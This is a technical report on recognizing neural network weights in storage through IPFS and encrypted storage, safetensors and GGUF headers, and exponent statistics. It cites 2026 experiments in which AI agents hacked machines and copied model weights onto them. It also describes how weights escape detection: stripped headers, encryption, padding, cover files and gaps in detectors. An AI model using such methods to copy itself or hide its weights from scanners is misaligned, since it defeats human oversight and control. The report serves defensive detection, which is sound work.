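# Recognizing neural network weights in stored data: file formats, statistical signatures and encryption

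## What is being looked for, and what a scanner can see

The weights of a neural network are the numbers it learned in training. A program runs the network by combining its input with these numbers, layer by layer. For most purposes, a copy of the weights is a copy of the model, because anyone with the file can run it using freely available software. On a disk, weights are a sequence of bytes among photographs, database backups and encrypted archives, and usually nobody has labeled them.

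The question is whether someone who finds such a run of bytes can tell that it holds weights. In this report, a blob is a run of bytes with no trusted label, and a scanner is whoever examines it, such as a storage provider, an investigator or a researcher. The blob's opening bytes may name a file format, its numbers may have the statistics typical of weights, its contents may match a model the scanner already has, and its length may fit that of a model. How useful this evidence is depends on what has happened to the bytes and on where in the network the scanner is.

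### Weights as stored numbers

Weights are stored in tensors, which are arrays of numbers with a fixed shape. About 70% of Llama 3.1 8B, an openly published language model with about 8 billion weights (or "parameters"), is in 96 matrices of the same size. Each contains 58,720,256 numbers, arranged in 4,096 rows by 14,336 columns or the reverse.

Each number takes up a fixed number of bits. FP32, the traditional format, has 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the mantissa (the digits after the leading one). BF16 keeps the sign and the exponent and cuts the mantissa to 7 bits. With sign bit *s*, exponent field *e* and mantissa field *m*, an ordinary BF16 number has the value

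(−1)^s × 2^(e−127) × (1 + m/128)

In BF16, a weight of 0.02 becomes *s* = 0, *e* = 121, *m* = 36, which is about 0.02002. Networks tolerate that much rounding well, and developers commonly publish language models in this format.

Quantization stores each weight with even fewer bits. A typical 8-bit format holds an integer between −128 and 127, which the software multiplies by a scale factor to get the weight back. Four bits allow only sixteen levels, so each small block of weights gets its own scale. With blocks of 32 weights and a 16-bit scale per block, storage averages (32 × 4 + 16) / 32 = 4.5 bits per weight.

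File size then follows, roughly, from the number of parameters times the bits per weight:

| Format | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 26 billion | 744 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 4 GB | 32 GB | 104 GB | 2,976 GB |
| BF16 | 2 GB | 16 GB | 52 GB | 1,488 GB |
| 8-bit | 1 GB | 8 GB | 26 GB | 744 GB |
| 4-bit | 0.5 GB | 4 GB | 13 GB | 372 GB |

The figures in the quantized rows are lower bounds because they leave out the scale factors, and real files can be much larger. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026), the file for a 1-billion-parameter model "quantised to 4 bits" was 768 MB, or about 6 bits per weight. Scale factors account for only part of the excess. The rest is probably tensors that the quantizing software left at higher precision, as such software often does with the table that turns words into numbers.

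### Why the question has come up in 2026

Two sets of experiments have made it less hypothetical. In May 2026 Palisade Research, a security research lab, reported that language-model agents could break into a machine through a flaw in a web application, extract credentials, and start a working copy of a model there. Qwen3.6-27B, an openly published model, succeeded in up to 33% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81%, but it copied Qwen's weights because it has no access to its own. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, the test machines had weak defences and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack.

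In October 2026, Anthropic published Zhou and Freeman's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which suggests that small models may be months away from copying themselves between cheap household devices. The replication test used eight emulated Android devices, each with a debugging port that the researchers had deliberately left open without authentication. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and ran on a separate server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. It installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model about a hundredth of its size, on each device. No small model has yet completed the whole process alone. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the post contained "more than a hint of vendor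 exaggeration" (Geo News, *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*, 2026).

Both tests put weights on machines that an agent had taken over, so extending their results to storage networks is an inference, though it seems a fair one. Zhou and Freeman note that such a program could carry its weights along or download them again from a public hub, and downloading them would involve somebody's storage service. The size of the weights also helps the defender, since a replicator has to move gigabytes. However, one device need not hold a whole model. In a separate experiment, the Anthropic team ran a 26-billion-parameter model spread over 15 TV boxes, and someone scanning a single box in such an arrangement might find only a slice of the model.

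### How storage networks hold and address data

Two arrangements matter most, and they differ in who can read the bytes.

The first is public content-addressed storage, where the address of a piece of data is derived from the data itself. The best-documented example is IPFS, the InterPlanetary File System, a peer-to-peer network. *Design and Evaluation of IPFS* (Trautwein, Raman and colleagues, 2022) describes what happens when a user adds a file. The software cuts the file into chunks, 256 kB each by default at the time, and runs each chunk through a cryptographic hash function, normally SHA-256. The 32-byte result, plus a few bytes of metadata, is the chunk's content identifier. The software then links the chunks into a graph. The top node's own identifier, called the root, is the address people use to share the file.

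The same data split into chunks the same way gets the same address, whoever adds it. If one byte changes, the identifiers of its chunk and of the root change too. The metadata includes a code for how the data is encoded (as JSON, for instance), but a scanner can't tell from that code that the contents are a neural network.

Chunking matters more for weights than for most files because weights are larger. A 16 GB model becomes about 61,000 chunks, and a single 4,096 by 14,336 tensor in BF16 fills 448 of them. The header, the opening bytes that describe what follows, is in the first chunk or the first few. Each later chunk contains about 131,000 numbers and no description of them.

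When a user adds a file to IPFS, it stays only on the user's own node, which sends out a provider record, a short notice that the node has the content with a given identifier. Twenty other nodes store the notice. By default, it expired after 24 hours unless the publisher renewed it, which the software did every 12 hours. Copies spread when people fetch the file, because a client by default becomes a provider of whatever it downloads (Balduf, Keizer and colleagues, 2023, *The Cloud Strikes Back*). Users often pay a "pinning service" to host a file if outside machines cannot connect to theirs, as is the case behind many home routers. A file that nobody else pins or fetches becomes unavailable when its publisher goes offline.

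The second arrangement is client-side encrypted storage, in which the user's device encrypts each file before upload and the provider never holds the key. The provider receives only ciphertext, but it still knows which account uploaded it, when, its size in bytes, and when someone downloaded it.

A user can encrypt a file and add the ciphertext to IPFS. Anyone with the address can then fetch the bytes, but only someone with the key can decrypt them.

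### Who sees what

A gateway is a web server that fetches IPFS content for people who do not run the IPFS software. It receives a web request containing an identifier and returns the matching data from its local cache, or from the network if the cache doesn't have it. This is about the best position a scanner could have, because the gateway's operator can see the identifier, the data and the requester's network address. However, the operator sees only what people request through that gateway.

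The operator of a storage node can read every chunk on it. A pinning service normally has whole files and the customer account linked to them. An ordinary node may hold only some of a file's chunks, so its operator could be looking at the middle of a tensor without knowing it.

Other participants can see addresses but not contents. IPFS keeps its provider records in a distributed hash table, an index shared by thousands of nodes. The operator of a node that serves part of the index can see which identifiers people announce and look up. Balduf and colleagues ran such a server under 20 identities and collected 290 million messages over two periods. Each message was recorded with the time, the sender's address and the key the sender was looking for. They also ran a monitor for Bitswap, the protocol nodes use to request data from their neighbours. The monitor recorded the requests that nodes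 broadcast to it but not the replies, and it was not connected to part of the network.

An outside crawler collects even less. It goes through the index, querying each node for its list of known nodes, and produces a map of machines that contains no information about files. In 101 crawls in April and May 2023, Balduf and colleagues found an average of 25,772 nodes per crawl and could contact and crawl about 17,991 of them.

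The crawler's operator can go further, because on a public network anyone who learns an identifier can request the data. The researchers sampled 200,000 requested identifiers a day from their Bitswap logs. Fetching 256 kB for each, enough to catch many headers, would come to roughly 50 GB a day, which one well-connected machine could handle. A stranger can therefore scan data on IPFS if its identifier has appeared somewhere and a node that holds the data is online, but cannot do the same with a private encrypted store.

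The two studies give very different pictures of how many parties would have to cooperate for a scan to cover most of IPFS. Trautwein and colleagues put less than 3% of nodes in large clouds, while Balduf and colleagues found almost 80% of the index servers there, and at least one cloud-based provider for nearly 95% of content. Much of the gap comes from how they counted. The earlier method counts every network address seen over the whole period, so a home user whose address keeps changing is counted many times. The later one counts the nodes in each snapshot and averages the counts. It is the better guide to where data sits on a given day, and it points to a fairly small group of companies. However, the figures are from 2023, and renting out a server does not in itself let a company inspect what its customer keeps on it.

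### Four states of a blob

What the scanner can learn also depends on the condition of the bytes.

A blob may be labelled with a header that names a model format and often lists the tensors and their shapes. The header makes the blob easy to recognize, but it doesn't prove that the blob contains model weights, because anyone can put such a header in front of other data.

The weights may be stripped, meaning that the numbers are unencrypted but the description of them is missing. Somebody may have removed it on purpose, but more often, probably, the scanner has only a chunk from the middle of a file. The numbers keep their statistical character and can still be compared with known models, but the scanner has to guess the number format and where each tensor begins and ends.

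Stored data may be encrypted. If the encryption is sound, the ciphertext looks like random bytes to a scanner without the key, whether the original data was weights or video. The scanner can still use the length of the encrypted data and the circumstances of its storage, such as when it arrived and who fetches it. A user or program can obscure the original length by adding extra bytes, called padding.

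Weights may also be hidden in a cover, which is an ordinary-looking file such as an image. The cover has a valid header for its own file type, so the scanner has to flag it as suspicious before looking for anything inside. Weights are large, though, and a cover can hold only so much hidden data before it stops looking ordinary.

These states can overlap, for instance when somebody encrypts weights before placing them in a cover. The state is also unknown when a scan begins, since a blob without a recognizable header could be stripped weights, ciphertext, or a format the scanner does not support.

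### How a test can be right or wrong

Two figures describe how well a test recognizes weights. The true positive rate is the share of weight blobs that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of all other blobs that it flags. Researchers measure both on data whose contents are already known, so the results apply to a real computer network only to the extent that this data resembles what people store there. A test that separates weights from English text could still wrongly flag scientific measurements, which are also long arrays of floating-point numbers.

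The third figure, the base rate, is the proportion of weights among all blobs stored on the network. When it is very low, most of the blobs a test flags can be something other than weights, even if the test has a low false-positive rate.

The base rate also depends on whether a blob is a whole file or a chunk of one. A 16 GB model stored as one file is a single item among perhaps millions of web pages and pictures. If files are split into 256 kB chunks, the same model becomes 61,000 items, while a small picture is still one. Weights are therefore likely to make up a far larger share of a network's chunks than of its files. A false positive rate measured on whole files may not hold for chunks, because each chunk contains less data to test.

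## Recognizing a model file by its header

The quickest way to test a blob for weights is to read its start. Most openly published language models come as safetensors or GGUF files, and both formats begin with a header that lists the tensors inside. A scanner can extract the shape and number format of every tensor from the header, and usually the design of the network, while reading a tiny fraction of the file. GGUF files open with a magic number, a fixed sequence of bytes that marks the format. Safetensors files have no magic number, so the scanner has to check whether the header is internally consistent and matches the length of the file.

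### Safetensors, byte by byte

Hugging Face, which runs the best-known public hub for models, designed safetensors to replace pickle, Python's general method of saving objects, because loading a pickle file can run arbitrary code. According to Hugging Face's *safetensors*, the first eight bytes hold the length of the header as a little-endian integer (least significant byte first). The header comes next, and numbers fill the rest of the file. The header is written in JSON, a text format for structured data, and must begin with an opening brace (byte 7B in hexadecimal).

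*Reading Safetensors Headers* takes SmolLM-135M, a language model with about 135 million parameters, as its example. The header is 30,368 bytes long, so the file opens as follows (offsets are positions counted from zero):

| Offset | Bytes in hexadecimal | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | A0 76 00 00 00 00 00 00 | Header length: 160 + 118 × 256 = 30,368 |
| 8 | 7B | Opening brace of the JSON header |
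| 9–30,375 | text | Rest of the header |
| 30,376 onward | numbers | Tensor data |

For each tensor, the header has a name and three fields. The field `dtype` gives the number format, such as BF16 or F32 (another name for FP32). The field `shape` gives the dimensions. The field `data_offsets` gives the positions where the tensor begins and ends, counted from the end of the header. A scanner can therefore work out a tensor's size in two ways, and the results have to match:

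end − begin = bytes per number × product of the dimensions

The first three tensors of SmolLM-135M pass. All are in F32, at four bytes per number.

| Tensor | Shape | Shape × 4 bytes | Offsets | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `model.embed_tokens.weight` | 49,152 × 576 | 113,246,208 | 0 to 113,246,208 | 113,246,208 |
| `model.layers.0.input_layernorm.weight` | 576 | 2,304 | 113,246,208 to 113,248,512 | 2,304 |
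| `model.layers.0.mlp.down_proj.weight` | 576 × 1,536 | 3,538,944 | 113,248,512 to 116,787,456 | 3,538,944 |

A second check compares the tensor offsets with the file's length. The format forbids gaps in the data, so the tensors must follow one another directly, and the last one must end at the end of the file. If the largest end offset is *E*, the header length *N* and the file length *L*, then 8 + *N* + *E* = *L*. A file that has been truncated or had data appended fails this check.

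The first nine bytes rule out nearly all random data, even without a magic number. Hugging Face limits headers to 100 MB, so the bytes at offsets 4 to 7 of a valid file are always zero. Eight random bytes form an acceptable length about once in 184 billion tries. With the brace also required, random data passes about once in 47 trillion tries, compared with one in 4.3 billion for a four-byte magic number. Any program that writes a 64-bit length followed by JSON will produce the same kind of opening, but the consistency checks rule out such files. mmapped.blog's *Transposing tensor files* (2024) proposes a variant of the format that starts with magic bytes and a version number. The magic bytes would make little difference to a scanner that already runs these checks, but the version number would help it detect a change in the layout.

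A detector in use shows how much depends on the exact checks. Galaxy is an open-source platform for analysing scientific data, and its safetensors detector, which Naghsh Nilchi, in *add safetensors*, contributed, works in this order:

1. Read the length, and reject zero or anything above 100 MB.
2. Confirm that the file is long enough to hold the header.
3. Look for the opening brace at offset 8 and a closing brace at the header's last byte.
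4. Parse the JSON, and accept the file if at least one entry has a `data_offsets` field.

The detector never compares shapes with offsets, so it would accept a header whose figures contradict each other. It can also miss genuine files, because the format allows spaces after the closing brace and a file that has them fails step 3. A program that rounds header lengths up to a multiple of eight bytes would add at least one space about seven times in eight. The tests that accompany the code might not reveal either problem, since they try it on only one model file and one file of another kind.

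A scanner can run most of these checks without downloading the whole file. Web servers commonly let a client request a range of bytes, so one request can fetch the eight-byte header length and a second can fetch the header. Hugging Face's model pages use this method to display parameter counts and layer information. For SmolLM-135M, the two requests fetch 30,376 bytes of a file of about 540 MB.

### GGUF

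GGUF belongs to llama.cpp, a project for running language models on ordinary computers, and to ggml, the software library underneath it. PRONOM's *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in the format registry of the UK's National Archives, dates its introduction to August 2023. A GGUF file opens with 24 bytes of fixed layout, which ggml's *gguf.md* specifies. For a worked case, Peterson (2025), in *Add support for gguf files*, used mxbai-embed-large-v1, a model that turns text into lists of numbers for search. It has 389 tensors and 23 metadata entries, so its first 24 bytes should be:

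| Offset | Field | Bytes in hexadecimal | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Magic number | 47 47 55 46 | "GGUF" |
| 4–7 | Format version | 03 00 00 00 | 3 |
| 8–15 | Number of tensors | 85 01 00 00 00 00 00 00 | 389 |
| 16–23 | Number of metadata entries | 17 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 | 23 |

The metadata entries come next, each consisting of a key, a code for the value's type, and the value. One key, `general.architecture`, is required and holds the network family, such as `llama` or `falcon`. Others are optional, including the model's name, author and license, and the person who quantized it. One record per tensor follows, with the tensor's name, up to four dimensions, a code for the number format, and the offset of its data. The format codes cover FP32, BF16 and about two dozen quantized layouts.

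Each tensor in a GGUF file has to start at a multiple of 32 bytes, unless the metadata sets a different alignment. The software that writes the file fills the gaps with zeros. If the tensor records end at byte 1,000, the software adds 24 zero bytes and the data begins at byte 1,024.

GGUF records where each tensor starts but not where it ends, so to check the file for consistency, the scanner has to calculate each tensor's length from its dimensions and number format. It then rounds the length up to the next multiple of 32 bytes and compares the result with the distance to the start of the next tensor. For example, a tensor of ten FP32 numbers takes up 40 bytes, so the next tensor should start 64 bytes after it does. For quantized tensors, the length also depends on how the format packs each block.

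The specification permits files in the opposite byte order, for the few machines that use it, but has no flag to mark them. A scanner can probably still detect them, because a version number of 3 reads as 50,331,648 in the wrong byte order.

### Other formats

Older formats either have weak markers or have strong markers for something much broader than neural networks.

| Format | Marker (hexadecimal) | How specific it is |
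|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, current | 50 4B 03 04, with an entry called `data.pkl` inside | The four bytes open almost any ZIP archive, including Word documents and Android apps. The inner entry is much stronger evidence. |
| Pickle on its own | 80, then a version from 02 to 05 | Weak. Almost any saved Python object can begin this way. |
| ONNX | None. Files usually begin with 08 and a small version number | Very weak. The scanner has to parse the file to be sure. |
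| HDF5 | 89 48 44 46 0D 0A 1A 0A | Identifies HDF5 reliably, but scientists use it for data of every kind. |
| NumPy (.npy) | 93 4E 55 4D 50 59 | Identifies a stored array reliably, but not what the array is for. |

Most researchers train networks with PyTorch, whose ordinary files contain a pickle. A scanner should examine these files without loading them, since loading could execute any code the file's author put there.

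ONNX, an exchange format for models, uses Protocol Buffers, a general encoding for structured data. This encoding limits a file to two gigabytes, according to mmapped.blog, so developers store the tensor bytes of larger models in a second file, which the ONNX file refers to. If the second file contains only the raw bytes, it has no header. A large model can therefore reach a storage network as a small recognizable file and a large unlabelled one, even when nobody is trying to hide it.

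### What existing detectors report

The standard Unix command `file` identifies files by comparing their bytes with a database of patterns. Each pattern comes with a message to print and further details to extract, according to Tribblix's *magic* manual page. When Peterson ran version 5.46 on a GGUF file in February 2025, the command printed only "data", which it does when the contents match none of its patterns. Peterson submitted a patch, and the maintainer accepted it on 10 March 2025.

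With the patch, the output for the same file begins "GGUF file format version 3, 389 tensors, 23 metadata entries". It then lists the architecture (BERT, an older type of language model), the model's name, its 24 blocks, its context length of 512 and its embedding length of 1,024. With an older pattern database, the command still prints "data". A commenter on the patch pointed out that it would be especially useful for the files of Ollama, a program for running models at home, because Ollama names its stored models after their hashes and the format can't be identified from those names.

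The rule first checks only for the four letters "GGUF" at the start of the file, which just meet the project's preferred minimum of 32 bits for an opening pattern. A text note that begins "GGUF is a file format" would also pass. The rule would then read the space after the fourth letter as version 32 and later letters as a count of more than seven quintillion tensors. A person would see that this was nonsense, but a script that searched the output only for "GGUF file format" would record a false positive. Checking that the version and counts are plausible is enough to prevent this.

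Peterson's patch covers only GGUF. It would be easy to write a pattern that matches the start of a safetensors file by looking for four zero bytes at offset 4, followed by a brace. However, the shape comparison that confirms a match requires a separate program to read the JSON and multiply dimensions.

Google's Magika identifies file types with a small neural network trained on examples of each type, rather than with rules that people have written. Google's *Magika* describes a training and test set of about 100 million files covering more than 200 types, and reports average precision and recall of about 99%. Precision is the share of files given a label that are actually of that type, and recall is the true positive rate.

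The tool is fast partly because it reads so little data. In the first version, which *Magika* (2024) describes, the network's input was 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of the file. This version took about 6 milliseconds per file, compared with 0.75 for the `file` command, but it was more accurate. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 4 percentage points above the best existing tool for binary formats and 22 points above for text. Current versions also read only a limited part of each file.

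The averages come from a test set with about the same number of files of every type. On a network where a type is rare, precision for that type will be lower than in the test.

A more basic problem for recognizing weights is that Magika seems to lack labels for safetensors and GGUF. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) lists PyTorch, ONNX, HDF5 and NumPy among the newly supported formats, but not these two. They are also missing from the 217 entries in *Enum ContentType*, the list of types in Magika's Rust library.

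That list had probably not changed by the spring of 2026. The *Model Card* for magika-java, a Java version of Magika, records 214 labels for `standard_v3_3`, Google's then-current model, which the developer copied in April. The Rust library's list also has 214 entries, excluding "empty", "undefined" and "unknown". The model card also mentions a larger file with 353 types, but according to Magika's documentation, that file describes every type the developers are aware of, including those a given model cannot detect.

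Magika therefore returns either a wrong type or a generic answer for a safetensors or GGUF file. The network always picks one of its labels and gives it a score. In the code of Google's *magika 1.1.0*, each type has its own threshold, and when the score falls below it, the program replaces the label with "unknown binary data" or, if the guess was a text format, plain text. The 99% figure doesn't apply to these files, because it covers only types that the model was trained to recognize. Until Google adds the two formats, a scanner looking for language models should run its own header checks before using Magika, or at least run them on the files Magika labels as unknown.

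### Chunks without headers

These tools are designed to read at least the beginning of a file, which a chunk from the middle of an IPFS file doesn't contain. At the default chunk size of 256 kB, SmolLM-135M would be split into about 2,000 chunks. The first would contain the entire header and the start of the embedding table, the tensor that turns words into numbers. The next 431 would contain only more of that table, each holding 65,536 FP32 numbers and no text.

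A scanner who finds the first chunk and can fetch the rest can work out which tensor is in which chunk, because the root of the file lists the chunks in order and the header gives each tensor's offsets. This works well for safetensors because one chunk has room for more than 2,000 header entries like those of SmolLM-135M, which take up a little over 100 bytes each. However, according to comments in Naghsh Nilchi's code, the headers of some large models are megabytes long.

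GGUF is less convenient here because the tensor records come after the metadata, which normally include the model's vocabulary. SmolLM-135M has 49,152 vocabulary entries, and in a GGUF version the vocabulary alone would overflow the first chunk, because GGUF puts an eight-byte length before each string and those lengths add up to 393,216 bytes. The first chunk would still contain the magic number, the counts and probably the architecture. The scanner could label the file from these, but it would need later chunks to check the label.

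Compression and encryption hide the header even when the file is whole. A compressed file starts with the compression format's marker, if the format has one, and the scanner has to decompress the file before looking for anything else.

### Missing and false headers

A missing model header is weak evidence that a blob contains something other than a model. *Magika* notes that markers in general are easy to lose when software copies or transmits content, and that people can falsify them to get past a filter. Any program that loads tensors from a file and writes them out as raw bytes also produces weights without a header.

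A header that passes every check is much better evidence, because an accidental match is extremely unlikely. It shows that somebody wrote a file in this format, but the file may not contain a model. The GGUF naming convention has a category for files that hold only a vocabulary and metadata, and another for adapters, which are small sets of changes to a model that the user must already have. A scanner can usually identify both from the tensor list. The convention also allows a model to be split over several numbered files, so a file that tests positive may hold only part of a model.

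Deliberate falsification is harder to rule out, since a consistent header is easy to compute and any bytes can follow it. The sample program that introduces the format in Hugging Face's documentation is not meant to deceive, but it produces such a file. It saves `model.safetensors` with two tensors, `weight1` and `weight2`, each of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers. The names, shapes and offsets are valid, but all 2,097,152 numbers are zero, so a scanner has to examine the numbers to find out that the file is not a model. The library would load it without an error, because it does not check the values of the tensors.

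## The statistical signature of floating-point weights

Weights without a header remain recognizable because most of them have similar magnitudes. A typical tensor contains small positive and negative numbers, and each number's exponent field gives its magnitude to within a factor of two. Eight exponent bits can represent magnitudes from about 10^−38 to 10^38, but a single tensor uses only a small part of that range. A few of the 256 possible exponents are therefore very common and most never appear, whereas in random bytes all 256 are equally common.

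### Where the pattern appears in the bytes

The BF16 form of 0.02 has sign 0, exponent 121 and mantissa 36. In binary these are 0, 01111001 and 0100100, and together they make the two bytes 3C A4 in hexadecimal. Most computers store the less significant byte first, so the file contains A4 3C. The boundary between the bytes does not match the boundary between the fields:

| Byte in the file | Contents | For 0.02 |
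|---|---|---|
| First (low byte) | Last exponent bit and all 7 mantissa bits | 1 0100100 = A4 |
| Second (high byte) | Sign and first 7 exponent bits | 0 0111100 = 3C |

The low byte looks almost random, but the high byte has a visible pattern because it contains only the sign and a coarse measure of magnitude. The value 3C covers positive numbers from 1/128 up to 1/32, and BC covers the negative numbers of the same size. If the weights follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 92% of the high bytes take one of six values: 3B, 3C, 3D, BB, BC or BD. In a hexadecimal printout of the file, every second byte repeats the same few values.

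In FP32, 0.02 is stored as 0A D7 A3 3C. The last byte is the same as in BF16, because BF16 is the upper half of FP32, but the pattern appears in every fourth byte instead of every second. *CacheOut* (2020) reports using this regularity to pick FP32 weights out of noisy data with 93% accuracy. FP16, an older 16-bit format with 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits, has a weaker pattern because two mantissa bits share the high byte with the sign and exponent. For Gaussian weights, the high byte carries roughly 5.5 bits of information in FP16, compared with about 2.7 in BF16.

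### The exponent entropy of a Gaussian

Entropy measures how unpredictable a field is. If the value *i* occurs with probability *p_i*, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

A field that always has the same value has an entropy of 0. An eight-bit field in which all 256 values are equally likely has an entropy of 8.

For a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the probability of each exponent is the probability that the magnitude lies between two successive powers of two:

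P(2^j ≤ |X| < 2^(j+1)) = 2 [Φ(2^(j+1)) − Φ(2^j)]

Φ(x) is the probability that the number is below x. For magnitudes from 1 to 2, this gives 2 × (0.9772 − 0.8413) = 0.272. That exponent contributes 0.272 × log₂(1/0.272) = 0.511 bits to the entropy. The others follow in the same way:

| Magnitude | Exponent field | Probability | Contribution to entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and above | 129 and above | 0.006% | 0.001 |
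| 2 to 4 | 128 | 4.5% | 0.203 |
| 1 to 2 | 127 | 27.2% | 0.511 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 126 | 30.0% | 0.521 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 125 | 18.6% | 0.451 |
| 0.125 to 0.25 | 124 | 9.8% | 0.328 |
| 0.0625 to 0.125 | 123 | 5.0% | 0.215 |
| Below 0.0625 | 122 and below | 5.0% | 0.315 |
| **Total** | | **100%** | **2.545** |

The probabilities fall faster above the peak than below it. Near zero the bell curve is almost flat, so each interval, being half as wide as the one above it, contains about half as many numbers. Above the peak, the curve drops so steeply that only about one number in 16,000 reaches 4.

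*LCT* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for compressing tensors during training, arrives at the same exponent entropy of 2.545 bits. It also calculates an entropy of 10.464 bits for the whole 16-bit BF16 number. A Gaussian therefore leaves 5.54 bits unused, 5.46 of them in the exponent, so a test that ignores the sign and mantissa loses very little information.

Real weights have a standard deviation well below 1, but this hardly affects the entropy. Halving every number lowers every exponent by one and leaves the shape of the histogram unchanged. Scaling by a factor that isn't a power of two moves some numbers across an exponent boundary, but the effect is tiny. For a standard deviation of √2, the entropy is 2.544 bits. A tensor's scale determines where the histogram peaks, which a scanner can read from the data.

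This calculation does not depend on training, so a file of Gaussian random numbers has the same exponent histogram, as does a network initialized with Gaussian noise but not yet trained. A scanner that finds the pattern has found numbers centred on zero, which may or may not be the weights of a trained model.

### What researchers have measured

Most of the measurements come from work on lossless compression, because predictable exponents can be stored in less space. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025) measured the large matrices of several language models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. *ZIPSERV* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues analysed the six largest groups of weights in Nemotron-H-8B. *NeuralZip* (Bravo, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) covered several model designs.

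| Source | Exponent entropy (bits) | How concentrated the exponents are |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (calculated) | 2.545 | The 7 commonest cover 97.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 2.6 | Only around 40 of 256 occur at all |
| Fan and colleagues | 2.57–2.74 | The 3 commonest cover over 67%, the 7 commonest over 95% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 2.58–2.70 | 9 to 11 cover at least 99% |
| Bravo and colleagues | 2.69–3.35 | Not reported in this form |

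Three of the four sets of results are within 0.2 bits of the Gaussian figure. The higher values that Bravo and colleagues found may come partly from pooling. Tensors with different scales have peaks in different places, so their combined histogram is wider than that of any one tensor. A scanner with a single chunk usually avoids this because its numbers come from one tensor. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) measures each tensor separately but still puts the unused capacity of BF16 weights at about 4 to 5 bits, a little less than the roughly 5.3 bits that most of the table implies. Even 4 bits is more than enough to tell weights from random bytes.

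The sign and mantissa contribute almost nothing to the signature. Bravo and colleagues measured an entropy of close to 1 bit for the sign and about 6.97 of a possible 7 bits for the mantissa.

Fan and colleagues also found that the seven most common exponents were consecutive numbers in 99.6% of the 3,875 matrices they examined from four model families. A window of seven consecutive exponents covered 97.1% of the weights on average, so the magnitudes of almost all the weights lay within a 128-fold range. The window's position depends mainly on the logarithm of the standard deviation, as *ZipCCL* (2026) shows for Gaussian weights. For a standard deviation of 0.02, the best window runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0625. Once the scanner has the histogram, checking for consecutive exponents takes almost no extra computation. The check would identify data that has few exponents for some other reason,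 such as a table that alternates between two kinds of number.

But weights are not exactly Gaussian. Zhu and colleagues compressed the Nemotron weights with codes designed for several distributions. In the feed-forward layers, a code designed for a Gaussian needed 4.18 bits per exponent, while codes for distributions with heavier tails, meaning more very large values, needed about 3.40. These outliers barely change the entropy, but they matter when choosing the distribution a scanner should compare its data with.

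### A likelihood-ratio test

A likelihood ratio compares how probable the data would be under two explanations. Here the explanations are that the numbers are weights and that the bytes are random. A scanner could run the test as follows:

1. Take several short samples from different parts of the blob, and discard any that contain a single repeated value.
2. Read each sample in every plausible layout: BF16 from two starting positions and FP32 from four.
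3. For each layout, build a histogram of the exponents and find its centre.
4. Shift a reference histogram, made from known weights, to the same centre.
5. For each number, take the probability of its exponent in the reference histogram and divide it by 1/256, the probability in random data. Add up the base-2 logarithms of these ratios.
6. Keep the layout with the highest total, and check that its centre and its mix of signs are plausible for weights.

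The second step is necessary because a chunk can begin in the middle of a number. If a safetensors header has an odd number of bytes, every BF16 weight starts at an odd position, and each 256 kB chunk after the first begins with the second half of a weight. Reading from the wrong position puts mantissa bits where the exponent should be, and the pattern disappears. Reading at the wrong width can also hide the pattern. If the scanner reads FP32 weights as BF16, the score drops sharply because every other value consists of mantissa bits. BF16 weights look plausible when read as FP32, but the BF16 reading scores higher because it has twice as many exponents.

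Hugging Face's upload software already uses a related check at scale. It cuts files into chunks of around 64 kB and predicts whether rearranging the bytes in each chunk would help compression. According to Hugging Face's *Xorb Formation & Serialization Format*, the software divides a sample of the bytes into four groups by position, counts the 1 bits in each byte, and measures how much the groups differ. On FP32 weights, the group with the signs and exponents should stand out. But the check responds to any data with a repeating four-byte structure, including ordinary integers, because it is designed to save space rather than identify weights.

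The fifth step produces a score in bits, and each bit doubles the odds in favour of weights. An exponent that makes up 30% of the reference histogram adds log₂(0.30 × 256) = 6.3 bits. One that makes up 5% adds 3.7. An exponent that weights use only 0.1% of the time subtracts 2 bits, because random data produces it more often. On average, each real weight adds

8 − 2.6 = 5.4 bits

provided that the reference histogram fits. Thirty weights, which take up 60 bytes in BF16, should score about 162.

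A scanner that tries six layouts and 20 possible centres has 120 chances to find a good score by luck, so it should subtract log₂ 120, or about 7 bits, from the score. That leaves 155 bits. Random bytes reach a score of *T* bits with a probability of at most 2^−T, so they would match this result less than once in 10^46 attempts. A few dozen weights are therefore plenty to distinguish them from random bytes, and a 256 kB chunk has about 131,000.

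Neighbouring weights could be related, which would make 30 of them less informative than 30 independent weights. Bravo and colleagues tested for this by coding exponents in pairs, which reduced the entropy by only 0.007 to 0.235 bits per exponent. Such dependence makes the score of real weights more variable but does not change its average or the bound for random data.

A badly chosen reference histogram is a bigger danger. Zhu and colleagues calculated the average number of bits per exponent needed to code data from one distribution with a code designed for another. The score per number is 8 minus this average. A heavy-tailed power-law reference needs 2.637 bits on Gaussian data, barely more than the ideal 2.545. But a Gaussian reference needs 80 million bits per exponent on power-law data, because it assigns almost no probability to very large values. A single outlier can therefore outweigh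 everything else in the sample. A scanner should use a heavy-tailed reference, or limit how much any one number can subtract from the score.

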